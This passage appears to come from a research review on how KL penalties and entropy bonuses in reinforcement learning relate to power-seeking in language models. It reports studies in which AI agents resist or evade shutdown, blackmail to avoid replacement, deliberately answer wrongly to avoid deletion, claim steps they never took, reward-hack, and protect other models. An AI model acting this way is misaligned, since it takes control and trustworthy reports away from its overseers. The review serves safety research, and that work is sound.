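Experiments show a similar dependence on length. *TRE* (2026), which proposes limiting exploration to plausible tokens, found that an entropy weight of 0.0001 helped with 32-token responses but not with 512-token ones. One bad token can ruin the rest of the response. If each token has a 0.1% chance of being such an error, 97% of 32-token responses contain no such error, but only 60% of 512-token responses do.

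The workable range of weights for an entropy bonus is narrow. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* found that a weight of 0.005 made a 7B mathematics model's entropy explode, while 0.001 did not. According to *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025), the bonus pulls every token towards the same tiny probability, which mostly raises the probability of wrong tokens. The paper proposes computing entropy over a smaller set of tokens that depends on the text so far. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) adds that the pressure towards wrong tokens grows with vocabulary size and response length.

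Whether engineers sum or average entropy across tokens also affects when a response ends. *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) penalizes the sum of token entropies to shorten responses, since each uncertain token adds to the penalty. A bonus on the same sum would reward longer responses. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) tracks the average instead, to make the measure less sensitive to length.

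### What developers use now

KL penalties remain common in RLHF, but they are disappearing from reasoning and agent training. In *Lecture 10* of a course on training language models, Lambert reports that the penalty was dropped for GLM-5, a 2026 model, to speed up learning. The recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have no KL penalty and no reference policy. In TMax, a project on agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and his colleagues found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they left it out.

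One reason for the change is that these models often learn from verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. Lambert considers such rewards much harder to exploit than a reward model. Long tasks have also created a different problem, because the model that generates the attempts may be several updates behind the one in training or run on software that calculates slightly different probabilities. In TMax, training became less stable when tasks lasted more than ten assistant turns. Developers therefore increasingly restrict how far the model moves from the version that generated the data, rather than from the original model.

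Some researchers still use a KL term, usually with a small weight. Examples include *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), which compares a new training algorithm with GRPO, and *Credit Where It is Due* (2026), which trains models to reason about images.

| Training recipe | KL weight | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| open-instruct, a public training codebase (Lambert) | 0.05 | Not given |
| GRPO baseline in *Target Policy Optimization* | 0.04 | Without it, errors increased when reward came only at the end |
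| Visual reasoning in *Credit Where It is Due* | 0.02 | Removing it changed accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points |
| Training on answers from older versions of the model (Shah and colleagues) | 0.005 | Steadied training that was otherwise unstable |
| School mathematics in *Target Policy Optimization* | 0.001 | Not given |

These weights would allow large departures from the reference model even if engineers put the penalty in the reward and summed it over the whole answer. At a weight of 0.04, a reward of 1 could offset the penalty on an answer that is 72 billion times less likely under the reference model than under the trained model. At 0.001, the factor would be about 10⁴³⁴.

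The policy that a KL term keeps the model close to can also change during training. The term with a weight of 0.04 in the table keeps the model near the policy that produced its latest batch of answers. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) instead uses a moving average of the model's past parameters. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the training of DeepSeek's models and a method called ProRL both periodically reset the reference policy to the current model.

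Huang and colleagues show why engineers might prefer resets. They construct a problem in which the original model gives the best answer at least one time in six, but ordinary training first makes that answer extremely rare, even as the average reward rises. Recovering then takes exponentially many steps. A fixed KL anchor doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty weak enough to allow a near-perfect final policy is too weak to stop the early drift. With resets, each round can have a strong penalty and the model can still eventually reach the best answer.

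Resets also let small departures accumulate. If training fully optimizes the KL objective in each round, every round multiplies an act's odds by exp(R/β), where R is its extra reward. A one-in-a-million act with an extra reward of 4β reaches a probability of 0.0055% after one round, 14% after three and 90% after four. The KL divergence from the latest reference can look modest in each round while the total departure from the human-imitation reference keeps growing.

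Practice with entropy is less settled. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, finds strong results both with and without an explicit entropy bonus. Developers still worry about entropy collapse, in which a model settles on a few ways of answering and stops exploring. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that many standard algorithms reduce entropy as a by-product of learning. It proposes a family of methods that adjust the advantage, and a separate method that sets different, adaptive limits on raising and lowering a token's probability. *Magistral* reports raising entropy by telling the model in its prompt to be as casual and as long as it wanted. Changing the update limits or the prompt can keep answers varied without rewarding the model for having more options later.

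### Whether a missing anchor settles the dispute

The choice between the two regularizers may seem to matter little in practice if developers use neither. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that when the KL weight is zero, the objective depends only on expected reward, not on the original model. Any incentive to seek power then comes from the task, as in Turner and colleagues' theorem about reward-maximizing agents.

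This conclusion is sound for the entropy bonus, which language-model training often omits or includes only in the update. The conclusion is less convincing for the anchor to human behaviour, because a model can stay close to its starting point without a penalty.

*RL's Razor*, a 2026 paper Lambert cites, found that on-policy training, where a model learns from answers it has just generated, favours solutions close to the original model. The loss of earlier abilities correlated closely with the model's KL divergence from the original on the new task. Another study he cites trained models to navigate with one set of direction words and tested them with another. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the changed task from 80.8% to 91.8%, and supervised training cut it to 1.3%.

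On-policy training has this effect because it can reinforce only what the model samples. Suppose the model from the earlier example starts by lobbying for a larger budget in 5% of episodes and copying itself onto outside servers in one in a million. If its behaviour changed little over a million episodes, it would lobby about 50,000 times but have only a 63% chance of copying itself even once. If both acts improved the reward, training would reinforce lobbying long before it had many examples of copying to reinforce. Power-seeking would therefore tend to start in familiar forms even without a KL penalty, so the habits a model learns from human text still matter.

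But this tendency is much weaker than a guarantee. The closest policy that solves a task may still be far from the original model. Çağatan and Akgün's entropy runs were on-policy and used very low learning rates, yet their divergence from the original model grew almost linearly, and the 2.8B model ended up exploiting its reward. A few lucky samples are also enough for a rare act to start becoming more common. A KL penalty in the reward would keep such an act rare unless its extra reward was large. Without the penalty, any extra reward is enough for training to keep making the act more common once the model has found it.

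## Measured power-seeking in models trained on human text

No published experiment appears to have trained the same model under several KL weights and measured how much each version sought power. Researchers have instead asked models about their preferences, compared models before and after tuning, and tested how agents respond when someone wants to shut them down. This work gives some evidence about whether power-seeking comes from human text or from the reward, but only indirect evidence about how a KL penalty affects it.

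The measures are also indirect, because nobody can calculate Turner and colleagues' measure of power for a working chatbot. Researchers rely on substitutes instead, and *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) gives refusing to shut down and cheating against a stronger chess program as examples. An agent might do either to complete a single task, without any wider tendency to gain power.

### Stated desires

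*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) presents an early, large set of tests with questions written by language models. In many of them, the model reads a first-person statement, such as a wish to shape politics and the economy to suit its own goals, and answers whether it would say this. According to *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), Perez and colleagues found that larger models expressed stronger preferences for preserving their goals, and that models with more RLHF training expressed stronger preferences for avoiding shutdown.

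The effect of model size is consistent with imitation, because a larger model can better predict what a person or fictional character would say about their goals. The effect of RLHF suggests that reward training strengthened the tendency. But longer training usually moves a model further from its reference model, even at a fixed KL weight, so the trend doesn't show what the KL penalty contributed.

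In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) used the same questions to compare three reward models. They ran reinforcement learning once with each, using the same prompts and starting from the same partly trained assistant with 175 billion parameters. One reward model favoured helpful and conventionally harmless answers, while the other two favoured whatever seemed best for humanity. Both "best for humanity" assistants expressed much less inclination towards power, wealth and survival than the first. Since all three had the same starting point, the reward must have made the difference, although the comparison included no untuned model.

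However, the two assistants also declined to express a view on almost everything else, including immigration, so they may have learned to disclaim preferences in general rather than lost a specific wish for power. The test can't show whether an assistant that disclaims any wish for power would act accordingly.

### Answers before and after tuning

He and colleagues (2025) compared reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained by RLHF. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios covering behaviour such as evading shutdown, self-replication and deception. According to *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025), reasoning models seem more likely to adopt dangerous instrumental goals such as power-seeking.

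This could mean that reward training produces the tendency, particularly since many recipes for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty. But reasoning models also differ from chatbots in their training data and in how long they reason before answering, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the KL penalty.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) ran the same scenarios on three versions of Qwen3, an open model family, at two sizes. The untuned base version only predicts text, the instruct version can follow requests, and the thinking version reasons at length. Each prompt ended with an instruction either to protect the ability to finish the objective or to be transparent and accept being overridden. Another model judged whether each response proposed or endorsed an instrumental strategy.

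| Qwen3 version | Told to protect its objective | Told to accept being overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 4B base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 4B instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 4B thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30B base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 30B instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 30B thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The base models gave instrumental answers about a quarter of the time even when the prompt told them not to. Learning to predict text is therefore enough to produce such answers, and tuning mostly made the models respond more strongly to instructions to give or avoid them. A base model is close to the usual reference policy in RLHF.

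Every prompt pushed the model toward or away from instrumental strategies, so these percentages don't show how often a model would choose one without that push. Base models also follow instructions poorly, so some answers in the last column may reflect confusion. The thinking models did not consistently score higher than the instruct models, which gives little support to He and colleagues' finding. Since the scenarios concern AI systems and ask only for text, a model could also produce an instrumental answer by continuing the story as a fictional AI would.

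### Reward and power in text games

MACHIAVELLI, a collection of 134 text adventures, measures choices instead of opinions. The player chooses each action from a list, and annotators have labelled the actions for their effects. The power score adds up physical energy, money, influence on others' well-being and social standing. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several agents on ten of the games, setting the power score of random play at 100.

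| Agent | Game points | Power score |
|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 |
| Llama 2 7B, a language model, with a plain prompt | 12.8 | 101.0 |
| Llama 2 7B with an ethical prompt | 12.4 | 99.4 |
| Reward-trained agent | 29.7 | 163.7 |
| Reward-trained agent with a penalty for harmful actions | 27.7 | 106.3 |

The reward-trained agent learned each game by trial and error, with nothing training it to imitate human play. It was rewarded for progress in the game, yet it gained far more power than random play did. Kaczér and colleagues report that in the original MACHIAVELLI study, by Pan and colleagues (2023), such tendencies appeared early in training and grew stronger. Imitation is a poor explanation for this behaviour, so it is good evidence that reward training alone can produce power-seeking acts.

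The language model may have scored low on power-seeking because it lacked the skill to gain power, rather than because human text restrained it. It earned hardly more points than random play. A more capable model might behave differently, since *AI Deception* reports that GPT-4 faced a sharp trade-off between acting ethically and succeeding in these games.

The last row suggests that the reward-trained agent didn't need most of the power it gained. With the penalty, it kept 93% of its points but lost 90% of the power it had above the random level. However, as with the Diplomacy agents, people had written every available move, so the games can't show whether an anchor to human behaviour would shift power-seeking from unfamiliar methods to familiar ones.

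### Shutdown tests with tools

Agents with tools can act on a preference for staying on. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a study in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 leading models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that continuing would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt said that allowing shutdown took priority over every other instruction, Grok 4's rate fell to 2%.

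The models seem to have resisted in order to finish the task. Google DeepMind researchers read Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning in the same environment and concluded in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main goal. Its resistance disappeared when the prompt made clear that shutdown had priority. Thorstad adds that resistance also disappeared when the researchers told models that they would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system, whereas an agent that valued its own survival should have resisted more.

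Training that rewards models for completing tasks could explain this behaviour, even if the models are not imitating a character that fears death. Thorstad also cautions that the study used a single task in which resistance did no significant harm, and that most of the problem was with Grok 4.

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to make their tests resemble ordinary office work and gave the agents little encouragement to misbehave. Each of the seven tasks had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. They ran ten models three times on eight versions of every task and measured the models' actions by checking the resulting files and settings.

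The agents took an instrumental shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these, a rate of 17%, compared with 2.2% for the other eight models. Blocking the official procedure raised the overall rate by 15.7 percentage points, but stressing the importance of success had no comparable effect. The agents thus took shortcuts mainly when the task required them, as we would expect if they had an instrumental motive. The ordinary setting makes role-play less likely, but the models may still have been copying how people bend rules at work.

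In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher rate when the task concerned the agent's own future. They ran 15 models through 142 scenarios in which a simulated person left the agent to carry out a decision about itself, such as accepting shutdown or reporting its own fault. Across 6,944 episodes, agents tried to prevent, delay or reverse an unwelcome outcome 26.4% of the time, and in 70% of those cases the outcome the person needed never happened. Rates of resistance ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents resisted most often, in 69% of episodes, when asked to give up access or computing resources.

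Some of the resistance depended on what the agent stood to lose. When a high score on a test would get the agent replaced and deleted, it deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of episodes, compared with 5% when it would not. But agents also resisted for the sake of others. An agent told to uninstall itself resisted in 10% of episodes, and in 54% when its memory held a clinic's only copy of some notes. Agents were at least as likely to resist a cost cut that removed an ordinary tool as one that removed the agent.

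Many of the agents' methods were familiar from human workplaces. In the closely controlled scenarios, agents that had to carry out the unwelcome step themselves often agreed to it and then put it off or went back to other work. When the step would happen by default, they mostly argued against it and less often cancelled it. This fits the view that human text shapes how models seek power. However, Zhang and colleagues had no human participants for comparison, and stalling is an easy tactic for any agent that controls the next step. They also attribute some apparent resistance, such as ending a conversation too early, to limited ability.

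The results also show a weakness of questionnaires, which record what agents say rather than what they do. Agents' words matched their actions in only 43% of the episodes with self-preservation. In 35%, the agent promised to take the required step and never did, and in another 9% it claimed to have taken a step that it had not.

These tool-based tests used finished models, and developers have not published the KL weights used to train most of them. One exception is Kimi K3, whose training recipe has no KL penalty. In SurvAIval it mostly objected openly, and the intended outcome usually still happened. Its resistance therefore took a recognizably human form even without a KL penalty during reinforcement learning. This is weak evidence about the penalty's effect, because Kimi K3 differs from the other models in many ways.

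Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of harm. Their main concern was that artificial test settings may not predict what models do in real use. The two 2026 benchmarks reduce that problem but don't remove it, and the gap between 5.1% and 26.4% shows how strongly the rate depends on the situations researchers choose.

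### Imitated characters and trained habits

A text predictor learns from what people write about AI as well as from how people behave, so an act that people rarely commit may not be rare under the reference policy. Suppose people would commit some drastic act in 0.01% of episodes, but the reference assigns a 10% probability to a threatened AI committing it. If the act earns an extra reward of 4β, a KL-penalized agent commits it 86% of the time with this reference, compared with 0.5% with a reference that matches human behavior.

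In a simulated company, Anthropic's Claude 4 model sometimes resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced. Anthropic considered three explanations: behavioural training had rewarded such acts, they had spread from other training, or safety training had left gaps in which the model fell back on its pretraining. It largely favours the third. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* quotes the company as blaming internet text that portrays AI as evil and saying that later training "wasn't making it worse".

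If this diagnosis is right, a stronger KL penalty towards the pretrained model would have preserved the tendency. Anthropic instead changed the training data. The Next Web (2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero on that evaluation. But Claude Haiku 5.5 showed self-preservation in 61% of its SurvAIval episodes, mostly by delaying, so success on one test did not carry over to another. Anthropic's research blog also describes newer simulated failures, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

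Role-play alone does not fully explain the blackmail. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of samples where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% where it stated that it was being evaluated. A model that was knowingly acting out a story should not have blackmailed so much less when it recognized a test. But a model can reproduce a character's behaviour without labelling it as fiction.

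In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such text directly by training four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model then chose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of short scenarios. The researchers had written matching training documents about good or bad AI behaviour for one group of scenarios but not for the other.

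| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, matching questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

This is the clearest evidence that the reference model can supply the tendency, because the models had received no reward training. The influence lasted after Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same further training, including direct preference optimization, which builds a KL penalty into its loss. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about aligned AI then chose misaligned actions 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

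The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI ended up behaving better than the one trained on ordinary text, so later training can reverse the bad effects of earlier training. The test also recorded forced choices between two written options, and models this small can't carry out the plans those options described.

Reward training can also teach a model one behavior while associations from human text determine what other behaviors come with it. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes, for example, an Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) in which models that learned to cheat for reward became misaligned more broadly. Ordinary alignment training made them behave safely in chat, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. It disappeared when the researchers used pretraining-style documents to break the association between cheating and being bad.

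Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found models protecting other models from shutdown, and suggested that the models might be copying how people protect those they care about. The researchers also considered whether the models have a general aversion to harming other agents. The behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Experiments that vary the KL weight

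Kaczér and colleagues ran the closest experiment to the missing one. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples in one narrow field starts to behave badly in others. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on subtly harmful answers, with and without a KL penalty towards the original model, and then asked it unrelated questions. After training on harmful legal advice, 25.3% of its answers were misaligned without the penalty and 2.2% with it. The penalty also cut misalignment by at least 90% after training on bad medical advice, security advice and code.

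Of the KL weights tested, those that reduced general misalignment also kept the model from learning the narrow task. The penalty also kept it from learning some harmless tasks. On arithmetic problems with redefined symbols, for example, the model learned to answer about a third without the penalty and almost none with it.

This shows that a KL penalty can stop unwanted behaviour from spreading, but it doesn't test anchoring to humans. Developers had already trained the reference model to be safe, the main training used examples instead of a reward, and the researchers scored answers rather than attempts to gain power.

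*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) shows that a KL penalty can do harm when the reference is worse than the policy that training would otherwise reach. Its models learned from an automatic check that accepted some cheating answers along with correct ones. In one setting, training suppressed the cheating by itself. Raising the KL weight to 0.3 removed that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, because the penalty kept the model close to the base model's mix of honest and cheating answers. A strong penalty would likewise keep one of Tice and colleagues' models near a reference that picks the misaligned action 45% of the time, and another near a reference that picks it 9% of the time.
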